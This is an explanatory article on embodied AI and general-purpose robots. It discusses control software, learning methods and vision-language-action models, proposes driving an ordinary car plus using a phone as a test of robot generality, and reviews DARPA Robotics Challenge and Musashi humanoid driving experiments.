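# Robots That Can Drive Cars, Use Phones and Handle Objects: A Test of General-Purpose Robotics

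## Robots with arms in places built for people

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts on the physical world through a body. It takes in camera images, joint angles and sometimes fingertip pressure, often along with a spoken or written instruction, and produces movement, whereas a chatbot takes in and produces words. Drones and self-driving cars are also examples, but much current work concerns robots with arms and hands, and sometimes legs, for use in kitchens, warehouses and offices.

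Factories have used robot arms for decades, typically to repeat one task in a space that engineers arranged around the arm. A general-purpose robot would do many different tasks, including ones it wasn't built or trained for, in spaces that people arranged for themselves. Driving an ordinary car from the driver's seat and operating an ordinary phone by touch can test how close a robot comes to this, because both machines were designed for people.

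### Bodies, joints and hands

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the official vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with a degree of autonomy that performs locomotion, manipulation or positioning. Autonomy here means doing the intended task from current sensing, without a person stepping in. By this definition, an arm that somebody steers from another room is only a "robotic device". Everyday usage is looser, and roboticists speak of teleoperating a robot, meaning controlling it from a distance.

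A robot arm is a chain of rigid links and powered joints. It ends in an end effector, the part that does the task, such as a welding gun or a gripper. A robot's degrees of freedom are the independent ways its joints can move, and a simple hinge adds one. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments published by the AI company Anthropic, used a fixed arm with 7 degrees of freedom, a four-legged robot with 12 and a humanoid with 29. The Walker S2, a humanoid that a German drugstore chain is trying out in its logistics, has 52, according to Industriemagazin's *Humanoide Roboter vor dem Durchbruch*.

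Nearly everyone who builds robots counts degrees of freedom by counting joints. In a later draft, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), the standards committee advises against using the term for a robot's motion. It reserves "degree of freedom" for the variables, at most six, that define the motion of a body in space.

"Humanoid" also has competing definitions. ISO defines a humanoid as a robot with a body, head and limbs that looks and moves like a human. *Humanoid Robots* (2025), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, describes a robot of human-like appearance, typically with two arms with hands, two legs, a torso and a head, that can perform tasks in an environment designed for humans "without the need to adapt it". Taken literally, this definition requires competence as well as appearance, so it would exclude a human-shaped robot that cannot open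 a door. In practice the IFR is less strict, and its catalogue also includes robots on wheels and robots with only an upper body.

Most of the economic argument depends on the clause about adapting the environment. Door handles are within reach of a human hand, stairs suit human legs, a brake pedal suits the reach and force of a foot, and a phone screen responds to a fingertip. Takayuki Ito, the president of the IFR, says there is demand for humanoids because "our environment is optimized for the human body". If a robot can use handles, pedals and screens as they are, the owner of an old warehouse can automate it without rebuilding it, and the same robot can in principle move on to the next building.

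The International Federation of Robotics does not expect humanoids to match conventional industrial robots on speed, precision, reliability or repeatability, and it notes that their batteries do not yet last a full working day on one charge. A purpose-built machine is likely to remain the better buy for a single task that never changes. A robot also doesn't need a complete human shape to work in every space built for people. One with two arms on a wheeled base can cross a flat floor to reach a refrigerator door, but it would need legs or something equivalent to climb stairs or press pedals.

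### Sensing, deciding and moving

A robot's software repeatedly reads the sensors, chooses a movement and sends commands to the motors. The program that chooses the movement is called the policy, and it is now usually a neural network. It takes input from cameras and touch sensors, which measure the surroundings, and from instruments inside the body that measure joint angles and acceleration. Sensing the body's own position and movement is called proprioception.

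One loop rarely suffices, because different decisions have different deadlines. A robot that starts to tip over has to shift its weight within a small fraction of a second, while the choice of which cupboard to open can wait. Designers therefore stack several loops on top of each other. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a humanoid maker's own account of its control software, gives a clear example with three layers:

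- The slowest layer interprets the scene and the instruction and sets a goal, such as carrying the bowls to the counter. In an earlier version, which Figure's *Helix* describes, this layer ran at 7 to 9 hertz (cycles per second).
- A faster policy turns that goal and the latest sensor readings into target positions for every joint, at 200 hertz.
- The fastest layer handles balance and contact and sends commands to the joint motors, at 1,000 hertz.

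When the top layer runs at 8 hertz, the bottom layer issues 125 rounds of motor commands between readings of the scene.

The required control rate depends heavily on the robot's body. A walking humanoid is dynamically stable, meaning it falls if its balance control stops. Berman and colleagues put the rate for controlling their legged robots' joints in real time at roughly 83 hertz. An arm bolted to a table doesn't need to balance, so it can often wait for a slow model.

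The layers also let designers choose where to connect a new model. The model might set motor forces directly, or only send instructions such as "turn left" to a policy that already handles walking. A model's control interface is the level at which it controls the body.

For arms, a common interface describes the motion of the hand and leaves the joints to other software. One action is then a list of seven numbers. Three give the change in position (forward, sideways, up), three give the change in rotation about the same axes, and the last one opens or closes the gripper. An invented example, in metres and radians:

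(0.02, 0, −0.05, 0, 0, 0.10, 1)

This moves the hand two centimetres forward and five centimetres down, twists it by about six degrees around the vertical axis and closes the gripper. Conventions differ, and some systems give target positions instead of changes.

The arm in the Anthropic experiments also has seven joints, but this is a coincidence. The seven numbers don't specify the elbow's position. A separate calculation, inverse kinematics, finds the joint angles that will put the hand in the requested place. ISO's vocabulary describes a hazard in this step under the term "singularity". Near certain arm postures, even a modest movement of the hand can require very high joint speeds, and the sudden motion may surprise a person nearby.

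### How policies learn

Most policies for handling objects start from imitation. A person teleoperates the robot through a task, often by moving a "leader" arm whose motion a second arm copies. At every instant, the software records the camera images, the joint readings and the person's command. One recorded attempt is called an episode. During training, the network receives the images and readings and outputs a command. An algorithm compares this command with the person's and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference. After training, the network's commands control the robot in place of the person's.

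This recipe has two difficulties. First, errors compound. If the hand drifts two centimetres to the left, the cameras show a situation that no demonstration covered, the next command is likely to be worse, and the drift grows. Second, many tasks can be done correctly in several ways. Suppose half the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right. A network that learns the average will drive the hand into the cup. Diffusion policies avoid this by starting from random numbers and removing the noise step by step, which lets them settle on one of the valid routes. Flow matching is a related method that usually needs fewer steps.

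Demonstrations take a long time to collect. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey by Kadam and Parsa (2026), describes several systems that adapt to a new task from about 50 demonstrations, but a policy meant for many tasks needs far more. The survey lists about 130,000 episodes for RT-1, an early Google model, and about 10,000 hours of robot data for π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. At 2,000 working hours a year, 10,000 hours is five years of full-time work for one operator. This explains the interest in video of people doing chores, which is plentiful and easy to collect. Such video contains no motor commands, so some researchers first train a network to extract action-like codes from it, then train a small decoder to map these codes onto a real robot's movements.

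Reinforcement learning does not require a demonstrator. The policy tries movements, a reward function scores the outcome, and training makes the high-scoring movements more likely. Repeated early failures would break a real humanoid, so engineers usually run this stage in simulation. Figure trained its balance layer in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, using over 1,000 hours of human motion data as a reference. No simulator gets friction or weight exactly right. Engineers usually compensate with domain randomisation, which varies such properties between simulated worlds so that the policy cannot depend on any single value.

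Researchers mostly train robots' legs and balance with reinforcement learning and their hands with imitation, partly because teleoperating a whole humanoid is costly. Some teams combine the two methods. They first train a policy by imitation, then improve it with reinforcement learning on real robots, using the robot's own attempts and the moments when an expert took over.

### Vision-language-action models

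For a long time, researchers trained a separate policy for each robot, task and setting. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is an attempt to avoid this. It is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on robot episodes until it also produces actions. They hope that its general knowledge carries over to robot tasks. For example, a robot dataset may contain no watering cans, but the web contains many, so the model may recognise one when somebody asks for it.

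Google's RT-2, which introduced the term in 2023, did this by treating movement as a kind of text. It divided the range of each number in an action into bins and gave each bin a symbol, so that the network could write out a movement as a string of symbols. This method doesn't change how the language model works, but it is slow because the network produces one symbol at a time. Sixteen actions of seven numbers each would take 112 symbols. Many later VLAs, including π0, add a dedicated component that uses flow matching to generate a whole series of movements together.

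Such a series is an action chunk. In the notation that Kadam and Parsa use, a VLA is a probability distribution

π(Aₜ | oₜ)

where oₜ is what the robot observes at time t (images, instruction, joint readings) and Aₜ is a chunk of H consecutive actions. Chunks reduce the compounding of errors, and they also bridge a gap in speed. The largest version of RT-2 ran at 1 to 3 hertz and OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, at about 6, while smooth motion takes tens of commands per second. If a model answers three times a second and the robot expects 50 commands a second, each chunk has to hold at least 17 actions.

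The drawback is that the robot acts on an old picture for a third of a second. If someone moves the cup in that time, the policy cannot react until the next chunk. The robot also pauses between chunks if the model waits for one to finish before computing the next. Computing the next chunk during the current one removes the pause, but the robot can jerk where two slightly different plans meet. A method called real-time chunking deals with this by keeping fixed the actions the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready, and planning the rest to follow smoothly from them.

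These robots need a good deal of computing power. In Kadam and Parsa's comparison of the main models, every developer that named its hardware ran the main network on a desktop or data-centre graphics processor or on cloud chips. In several cases that computer is not on the robot, so the robot depends on a network connection.

World-action models, a newer family, are typically built from a network that generates video. They predict what the cameras will show next along with the robot's actions. The argument for this design is that a model can learn from video how objects move, which is hard to learn from captions. World-action models are weaker than VLAs at language and reasoning, and researchers have begun to use ideas from each design in the other.

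### Two ways to operate a machine

A computer can operate a car or phone through the device's electronics, or a robot can use the same controls a person would. In a robotaxi, a built-in automated driving system sends steering and braking commands over the car's wiring. A robot in the driver's seat of an ordinary car would have to turn the wheel, press the pedals and watch the road from where a driver sits.

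A phone can likewise be operated through software or by touching its screen. Most software agents that operate phones rely on the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that lets a computer inspect an Android phone and send it commands. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *See-Control*, instead used a small robotic arm that taps and swipes on the screen and can work on any make of phone. They point out that the debug bridge works only on Android, requires the phone to be in developer mode and passes private content through a channel never intended for household use.

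Controlling a device electronically is far easier where a connection is available. A single command through the debug bridge can go back a screen, close an app or type a sentence. To type, a robotic arm must find and hit each key on the screen, and glare, friction and slight misalignment all cause errors that do not affect software commands. However, the arm does not need a manufacturer to provide a connection or a programmer to write new code for every model of machine.

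Some systems combine physical control with digital input. The arm that Zhao and colleagues built touches the phone's screen, but its software receives the image digitally through screen mirroring rather than from a camera pointed at the screen. A robot driver could likewise turn the wheel by hand while reading its speed from the car's diagnostic port. Whether a robot uses a machine the way a person does therefore depends on how it gets its information as well as how it works the controls.

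## What driving and phone use would show about a robot's generality

The case for using driving and phone use together as a test of generality has three premises:

1. Designers made cars and phones for human bodies and human minds.
2. Driving and using a phone require very different skills.
3. If one unmodified robot does both well, without preparation for either, it can probably do much else.

Driving a car and using a phone are not an established test of a robot's generality, and the pairing does not appear to come from any published proposal. The nearest thing is an event in roboticist Benjie Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that requires a robot to get into a car and fasten the seat belt, but involves no driving or phone use.

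### How well the premises hold

Cars mostly fit human bodies. A driver's seat fixes where the hips, feet, hands and eyes have to be, so robots with other proportions struggle to fit. TechRadar's *Forget self-driving cars, the robot can get in and drive for you* quotes researchers who say that robots in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, an American competition that ended in 2015, steered with one arm and needed a special jig to sit on the seat.

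Cars and phones are also designed for human minds. Road signs, dashboard symbols and phone menus are meant for someone who can read, knows what a car park is and can guess what an unfamiliar icon means. This is a good reason to test robots on cars and phones, but it also makes a pass harder to interpret. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, warns that tests for humans rely on the assumption that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A driving examiner doesn't check whether the candidate knows that a child may follow a ball into the road, so a machine could pass without knowing this.

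Driving and using a phone require very different skills. A driver continuously controls a heavy moving object among people who react to it, and cannot pause or undo a mistake. A phone user makes small, precise touches, can stop to read between them, and can reverse most errors by tapping "back". Being good at one kind of task doesn't seem to make a robot good at the other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that robots already deliver food in several cities and move goods around warehouses, while most tasks that involve handling objects remain in the lab.

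However, the similarity between cars and phones weakens the pair as a test. Both are control panels, with rigid controls that stay in place and turn a small movement into a large effect. Neither involves cloth, liquids or anything slippery. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, his first set of challenges, Holson listed what robots trained from demonstrations generally lacked in 2025: force sensing at the wrist, fine control of the fingers, a sense of touch, and precision better than about 1 to 3 centimetres. Typing on a phone requires greater precision, because each letter key is well under a centimetre wide. But a robot might drive and type without any sense of touch, so success at both would be weak evidence that it could do laundry or cook.

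Inferring many skills from a few has a poor record. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human breadth, gives two examples. In 1958 Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, and in 1976 I.J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine ultra-intelligence very close. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, but *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) notes that it could not apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Newell and colleagues had cautioned that some trick might do for chess what the wheel does for the leg, working superbly but revealing nothing about human thought.

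MIRI's other example is driving. A researcher in the 1960s could reasonably have thought that a car as capable as Google's driverless car was a sign that AGI had arrived. Google got there with what MIRI calls "cheats", such as mapping the roads very precisely beforehand. So the driving half of the proposed test could already have misled people about a robot's generality.

### Engineering each skill separately

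The main objection, which follows from this history, is that a robot could drive and use a phone without being general. A company could give a humanoid one program for driving, another for phones, and a simple switch between them, and the robot would still be unable to use a washing machine. Adams and colleagues call this the "big switch statement" approach. Replacing the two programs with a single neural network doesn't remove the problem, because a developer can train one network to do only those two tasks.

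How much a pass should change anyone's mind depends on how easily such a narrow robot could also pass. In the terms of Bayes' rule:

odds of generality after a pass = odds before × P(pass | general robot) / P(pass | narrow robot)

Suppose a general robot would pass the test 80% of the time, and a robot engineered for the two tasks would pass 60% of the time. The general robot is only 1.3 times as likely to pass, so a pass is almost no evidence of generality. If stricter conditions cut the narrow robot's chance to 5% and left the general robot's at 80%, the general robot would be 16 times as likely to pass. Starting odds of 1 to 10 that a robot is general would then rise to 16 to 10 after a pass, or about 62%. Most of the test's value therefore comes from its conditions rather than from the choice of driving and phone use as tasks.

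A recent experiment shows how quickly developers can prepare for tasks they know about. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the company's attempt at Holson's first list, which included using a key and spreading peanut butter. The company fine-tuned its general robot model, training it a little further on data for each task. Most tasks needed less than 9 hours of data. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. When the company instead fine-tuned a vision-language model with no earlier robot training, no attempts succeeded and average progress was 9%.

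The broad earlier training clearly mattered, so this isn't pure task-by-task engineering. But the skills may not generalise far. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock. He added that each step toward generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data.

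### Conditions for a pass

The reply to the objection is to make the test hard for a robot that developers prepared for exactly these two tasks. Six conditions do most of this:

- **One robot and one policy.** Nobody changes the body, the tools or the software between the car and the phone. The policy can have several layers, as Figure's does.
- **An unmodified car and phone, both new to the robot.** The examiner might rent the car and borrow the phone, after checking that neither model was in the training data.
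- **No cable and no jig.** The robot sees the road and the screen through its own cameras and works the controls with its own limbs. This excludes diagnostic ports, screen mirroring and knobs bolted to the steering wheel.
- **No teleoperation.** A safety driver may sit beside the robot with a second brake, but any intervention makes the attempt a failure.
- **Withheld tasks.** The developer doesn't learn the route, the car park or the app until the attempt begins.
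- **A stated success rate.** The examiner fixes the number of attempts beforehand and publishes all of them.

The last condition exists because a video of one success proves little. A company whose robot succeeds 52% of the time has about a 97% chance of filming at least one success in five tries.

People take driving lessons without being considered narrow, so "without preparation" should not rule out all training. In discussing a test based on making coffee, Adams and colleagues suggest that a week of practice in various homes would prepare a ten-year-old for the vast majority of kitchens. By the same standard, a robot could have general training in driving and phone use, but none on the examiner's car, route or app.

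If driving and phone use became a famous test, developers would collect thousands of hours of data on both, which would make the test a weaker measure of generality. An examiner could respond by adding unannounced tasks of similar difficulty, such as using a petrol pump, a ticket barrier or an unfamiliar washing machine. Adams and colleagues similarly recommend that AGI tests use a few dozen related tasks, in a setting chosen from a broad class and not named in advance. An independent body would have to keep the tasks secret. Interest in shared tests is growing. The American standards institute NIST is among those preparing humanoid challenges for a robotics conference in December 2026, according to the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

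Withholding test tasks from a robot's builders probably matters more than requiring the robot to run on a single policy. Outsiders can't easily inspect a company's software, and there is no clear line between one layered policy and several policies. Adams and colleagues don't rule out that human intelligence is itself a big switch statement, meaning code that selects which of several routines to run. A collection of specialised programs that can handle tasks its builders never saw is general for the purposes of this test.

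### Four hard cases

Several existing kinds of system do part of what the test requires:

| System | What it demonstrates | Where it fails the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Driving in real traffic | The driving system is part of the car, and it has no hands for a phone |
| Language model wired to a car | Driving decisions by a model with broad knowledge | Commands travel by cable, and no limb touches a pedal |
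| Desk-mounted arm that taps a phone | Physical use of a touchscreen | It cannot get into a car, or even pick up the phone |
| Teleoperated humanoid | A body with enough reach, strength and dexterity | A person does the perceiving and deciding |

Robotaxis drive far better than any humanoid. They show that software can make driving decisions, and also how long it can take to turn that ability into a product. Holson notes that Waymo had cars on the road in 2009 but that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Robotaxis don't show that the same software would work for a robot in an ordinary driver's seat. The software relies on sensors around the outside of one kind of vehicle, while the robot has to look through the windscreen and use the mirrors.

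A language model connected to a car comes closer to the spirit of the test, since the same model might also operate a phone through software. Success at both tasks would be fair evidence of broad judgement, but it wouldn't show whether the model could control a robot's body. Anyone interested in whether AI can act in places built for people needs evidence about both judgement and physical control.

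The arm that Zhao and colleagues built also breaks the rule against data links, because it relies on screen mirroring. Pointing a camera at the screen instead would fix that. The arm would then pass the phone half of the test, provided somebody had already unlocked the phone and placed it in front of the arm.

Teleoperation is useful for checking a robot's hardware. If a skilled operator cannot get a humanoid's legs past the door sill of a small car, the body needs work, and better software won't help. If the operator can drive the car and type on the phone, most of the remaining problem is software. Viewers do confuse hardware with software. The Robot Report found that most social media comments about the running and boxing at Beijing's first World Humanoid Robot Games, in 2025, pointed out that people with joysticks or tablets were controlling many of the competitors.

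### One errand from start to finish

Suppose someone gives a robot a car key and an unlocked phone, with a single instruction to take the bag on the back seat to the reception desk of an office in town. The robot has never used this car or phone, or been to this office.

To drive a car, a robot first has to open the door, lower itself onto the seat while bringing both feet past the sill, close the door and fasten the belt. It then has to work out how this particular car starts, where the gear selector is and how the parking brake releases. On the road it has to use its feet, hands and cameras at once and stay upright in the seat when the car brakes. Musashi, a University of Tokyo humanoid with artificial muscles and a more human build than most, could press the pedals and turn the wheel, but it couldn't get in by itself and never drove faster than 5 miles an hour.

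Parking involves reading as well as steering. A sign may reserve some bays for residents until six o'clock. It may also list a payment app and a location code, which the robot must remember or go back to reread.

To pay for parking, the robot holds the phone in one hand and taps with the other, or finds somewhere flat to put it down. It opens the app, enters the code, chooses a duration and types the car's registration number, which it may have to walk around the car to read. If it gets one digit wrong, the app accepts the payment for somebody else's car without showing an error, and a fine arrives weeks later.

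The robot then has to carry the bag, which, unlike the car and the phone, has no fixed shape. The bag's contents shift as the robot lifts it. The office door may also be heavy and close by itself, so the robot has to manage it with one hand or a shoulder.

The robot has to find out for itself that parking costs money. Adams and colleagues consider this the real difficulty of household tasks, where a robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them". The risk of failure also compounds over a long errand. If each of the five stages (entering, driving, parking, paying, carrying) succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole errand succeeds 59% of the time. At 52%, the average Physical Intelligence achieved on its separate tasks, the errand would succeed about 4% of the time. These estimates are rough because real failures aren't independent, and a robot can correct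 some mistakes, such as a mistyped code, but can't undo a collision.

### How other tests compare

Alan Turing's 1950 test consisted entirely of conversation. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) reports that critics have long complained that the test focuses too much on language and isn't grounded in the physical world. Several later proposals give the machine a body or a job.

The coffee test is the best known of these tests. In 2007 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Adams and colleagues turned his remark into a procedure. The robot starts at the door of a typical home, knocks or rings, explains itself to a householder unconnected to its developers, finds the kitchen and the supplies, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.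 The researchers thought the test would be extremely hard to cheat, because the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore.

That economic argument is weaker now that a robot can learn one known task from a few hours of data. Testing the robot in an unfamiliar house still guards against such narrow training, and in one respect a house is a better choice than a car, because kitchens vary more than driving controls do. But making coffee involves little reading and no fast traffic.

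In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed a much larger test, the employment test, which requires AI to do the jobs that people do for pay. The Foresight Institute quotes his suggestion that progress could be measured by the share of jobs machines can do. The list of jobs in his lecture slides includes office work, such as financial examiner and computer programmer, and physical work, such as housekeeping cleaner. Adams and colleagues treat the coffee test as a special case of the employment test, and the driving-and-phone pair could be another. MIRI, which favours Nilsson's test, suggests giving machines a vocational exam for each important job, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. Nobody could engineer a separate solution for each of thousands of jobs at reasonable cost, so the employment test largely escapes the main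 objection. However, it would be an enormous test to run, while driving and phone use could be tested in an afternoon.

Forecasters need a criterion that somebody can judge as met or not, which tends to make it narrower. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, sets four criteria that one system must meet. Three concern conversation, exam questions and programming. The fourth is physical and requires the system to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions. According to Manifold's copy of the question, the criteria exclude a set of specialised subsystems cobbled together, which is the same idea as the one-policy condition. But they name the kit in advance and accept a single demonstration, so a developer could train its system on that kit. A credible statement by the developer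 that its system could meet all four criteria would also settle the question, without any demonstration.

Public competitions are even easier to misread. Fortune (2026) reported that the second World Humanoid Robot Games, in August 2026, had more than 2,000 robots and 51 events. Two humanoids ran 100 metres in 9.39 and 9.47 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, and then hit a padded wall, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. The best time a year earlier was more than 20 seconds, SBS reported. Like Deep Blue's success at chess, this remarkable progress at running in a straight line is little evidence of ability at anything else.

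Holson wrote his challenges because the 2025 Games had disappointed him and he wanted robots that do chores. His first list had 15 events in five categories, including events involving self-closing doors, inside-out socks and a greasy pan. Each entry had to be an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. He expected the hardest events to take a year or more, and Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months.

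The rules of this contest were easier on entrants than the conditions above, because Holson published every task and the first successful video won. He also allowed robots ten times as long as he had needed himself. That allowance is fair for making a sandwich and probably for typing a registration number, but not for driving, because a robot that took ten times as long as a person to brake would hit the car in front.

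## Driving an ordinary car from the driver's seat

As of October 2026, no robot appears to have got into an ordinary car, driven it in traffic and got out without help. Robots have managed most of the separate parts of the task: sitting, starting the car, steering, working the pedals, watching the road and mirrors, and getting out. They did so only with an operator in control, in an adapted vehicle, or at about walking pace. Most of the evidence comes from an American contest in 2015 and from a University of Tokyo project whose robots have artificial muscles.

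### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, organised the DARPA Robotics Challenge in response to the Fukushima nuclear accident, which had shown a need for robots that could work where radiation or unstable buildings keep people out. Each robot had an hour for eight tasks. It did not have to get into the vehicle, but it had to drive it to the site, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in drywall, do a surprise task with its hands, cross rough ground or debris, and climb stairs.

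A team from the University of Bonn came fourth with a robot called Momaro, which completed seven of the eight tasks in 34 minutes. Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues (2018) describe it in *NimbRo Rescue* as a human-like upper body with two arms, mounted on four legs that end in steerable wheels. A human operator drove the car by turning a remote steering wheel and pressing a remote accelerator pedal while watching camera images and a 3D view of the scene, and Momaro's limbs reproduced those movements on the real controls. The robot sat sideways on the passenger seat, and the team had attached wooden bars to the steering wheel and a lever to the accelerator.

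This was normal for the contest. Schwarz and colleagues considered its tasks beyond the reach of autonomous robots and explain that teams often relied on teleoperation instead. DARPA made teleoperation harder by degrading the communication link for four indoor tasks, but not for driving, so the vehicle task mainly tested the robots' bodies.

In *Toward Autonomous Driving by Musculoskeletal Humanoids* (2024), Kawaharazuka, Tsuzuki and colleagues at the University of Tokyo attribute the contest's seating jigs and one-armed steering to the robots' rigid bodies and unsuitable proportions. Stiffness is a particular problem when a robot steers with two hands, because both are attached to the same rigid wheel. If the software puts one hand a few millimetres out of place, the motors of the two arms strain against each other, which steering with one arm avoids.

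The seat also holds the robot up while it drives, but to get out, the robot has to shift its weight onto one foot beside the car. Most teams in the finals brought robots that walk on two legs, yet four of the five best-placed robots combined legs with wheels or tracks. Momaro's designers chose four legs because two-legged robots of the time often fell on uneven ground and mostly couldn't get up again.

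### A body that fits the seat

Musashi, the Tokyo robot, is meant to copy the human body closely enough to fit a car seat. It has 74 muscles and 39 joints, not counting the hands. Each muscle is a motor that winds a strong synthetic cord around a pulley, and sensors measure the cord's length and tension and the motor's temperature. The muscles work in opposing pairs or groups, like the biceps and triceps. In the upper body, a piece of rubber at the end of each cord adds springiness.

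Opposing muscles let Musashi change a joint's stiffness without moving it. When both sides pull harder, the joint resists a push more strongly. Kawaharazuka and colleagues tested this by dropping a 5 kg ball onto the robot from a height of one metre. The highest muscle tension was 150 newtons when the body was soft and 250 when it was stiff. Musashi used stiff fingers to move the indicator lever, while its soft body let it sit in the car without a jig and turn the wheel with both arms.

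The robot's sensors are also modelled on human senses. The researchers considered lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and radar, but chose two movable camera eyes. The robot could use them to spot a person in a side mirror. Its feet measure force over their whole surface, including the top. When a foot slipped during braking, the robot detected the pedal against its instep and put the foot back.

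In separate tests, Musashi also turned a key and pulled a handbrake, but nobody has combined these actions with driving in one continuous run.

### Turning the wheel

Muscles make a robot's body forgiving but hard to control. In an ordinary robot arm, each joint has a motor and a sensor that reports its angle, so the software can command an angle of 60 degrees and get very nearly that. Musashi's software has to command cord lengths instead. The right lengths depend on tension as well as joint angle, because cords and rubber stretch under load.

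A neural network learns this relationship:

l = h(θ, f)

Here θ is the list of joint angles, f the list of muscle tensions and l the list of muscle lengths. To put an arm in a given posture, the software specifies the angles and tensions, and the network outputs the lengths the motors should wind to. The researchers first trained the network on artificial data. It then kept learning from the real robot, whose sensors measure the angles, tensions and lengths after every movement.

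With each repetition, Musashi turned the steering wheel further while the tension in ten shoulder and elbow muscles fell. Errors in the map had made opposing muscles pull against each other, and correcting those errors let more of their effort go into turning the wheel.

A driver holds the wheel nearly still for much of a journey, and motors get hot when they pull constantly. To reduce this heat, the software has a reflex that acts whenever the robot holds a posture. It slackens the robot's muscles one after another, starting with those that contribute least, and stops once a joint begins to move. The wheel supports the hands, so even muscles that were doing useful work can relax a little. A separate safety reflex lets out the cord of any muscle that exceeds its tension or temperature limit. This protects the motor, but in a car the overheated muscle might be the one holding down the brake,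 so a version for road use would need a rule for such conflicts.

Kengoro, an earlier robot from the same laboratory, shows how much depends on the learned map. Like a person's shoulder, Kengoro's has a blade that slides over the ribs and an open ball joint, which make its joint angles hard to measure. Koga, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Body Image Acquisition and Posture Generation with Redundancy*, worked around this with visual markers. They took the steering wheel off, put one marker where its centre had been and another on the robot's hand, and had Kengoro adopt a range of steering postures. For each posture, the software estimated the joint angles from the hand's actual position, as seen by the head camera.

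Before this training, Kengoro's hand came off the wheel almost as soon as the experiment began. Afterwards, the robot turned the wheel steadily by 10 degrees in each direction, which might be enough for a gentle bend, though not for a street corner. A person also had to set the robot's starting posture, and the wheel had to stay in the same place relative to the robot's body.

### Working the pedals

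Controlling a car's speed with an ankle is difficult because the pedal mainly affects acceleration, and the speed responds late. In *Task-specific Self-body Controller Acquisition by Musculoskeletal Humanoids*, Kawaharazuka, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict what the car would do, then used its predictions to choose pedal movements.

The training data took one minute to collect. Five times a second, the software changed the ankle angle by a random amount, on average pressing further when the car was below the target speed and easing off when it was above. This produced 300 data points. Nobody demonstrated how to drive, so the method differs from the imitation learning behind most robot hands. The network learned the following function:

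(s₁, s₂, …, s₃₀) = f(i₀, u₁, u₂, …, u₃₀)

The starting state i₀ contains the car's speed and acceleration and the ankle's angle and speed. Each u is a planned ankle angle, and each s is the car speed that should result. The forecast covers six seconds in thirty steps of 0.2 seconds each.

A forecast does not say which plan to follow, so the software searches for one. It gives each plan a penalty:

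L = (mean squared error in speed) + α × (mean squared change between successive ankle angles)

The first term grows when the forecast misses the target speed, and the second discourages jerky footwork. A larger α makes the driving smoother but slower to respond. Every fifth of a second, the software goes through these steps:

1. It takes the previous plan, drops the step already used and repeats the last angle to fill the gap.
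2. It makes ten variations by adding random noise of up to 5 degrees.
3. It runs all eleven plans through the network and calculates their penalties.
4. It works backwards through the network to find which changes to the ankle angles would reduce each penalty, and adjusts the plans accordingly. After ten rounds it keeps the best plan and refines it in twenty rounds of smaller adjustments.
5. It sends only the first angle to the robot, then starts again.

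Engineers call this general approach model predictive control. It is useful mainly because its forecast accounts for the delay between pressing the pedal and reaching the intended speed.

The team compared the learned controller with two hand-designed ones. One was a standard PID controller, which sets its output from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. It worked directly from the error in speed. The other first calculated the acceleration the car needed, which suits the way a pedal works. The times below are how long each controller took to get within a set margin of the target speed and stay there.

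| Controller | 5 km/h, within 20% | 10 km/h, within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| PID on speed | 22.9 s | 27.5 s |
| Hand-designed, using acceleration | 10.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Learned | 0.9 s | 5.3 s |

The project's overview paper reports only the contrast between 0.9 and 22.9 seconds, which overstates the learned controller's advantage. The learned controller was about twelve times as fast as the better hand-designed one at 5 km/h, but less than twice as fast at 10 km/h. The researchers say different settings might have improved the hand-designed controllers, although stronger settings made the speed swing up and down in their tests.

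All of these results come from a stationary car indoors, with its driven wheels turning on free rollers and its front wheels held by stoppers. The robot used only its ankle. The method may also be hard to extend to the whole body, because the number of possible commands grows exponentially with the number of joints. A minute of random movement that covers one ankle's commands well would barely sample those for two arms and two legs.

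### Musashi outdoors

For the outdoor tests on a university campus, the robot sat in a Toyota COMS, an electric microcar that IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robots Being Developed to Drive Cars* dates to 2012. The researchers limited the motor's torque to 5 newton-metres and fitted the car with an emergency stop button. The button matters because freezing a robot whose foot is on the accelerator would not stop the car. The robot's head held the computers for its motors, eyes and ears. A computer in the boot ran the recognition software, and another outside did the rest.

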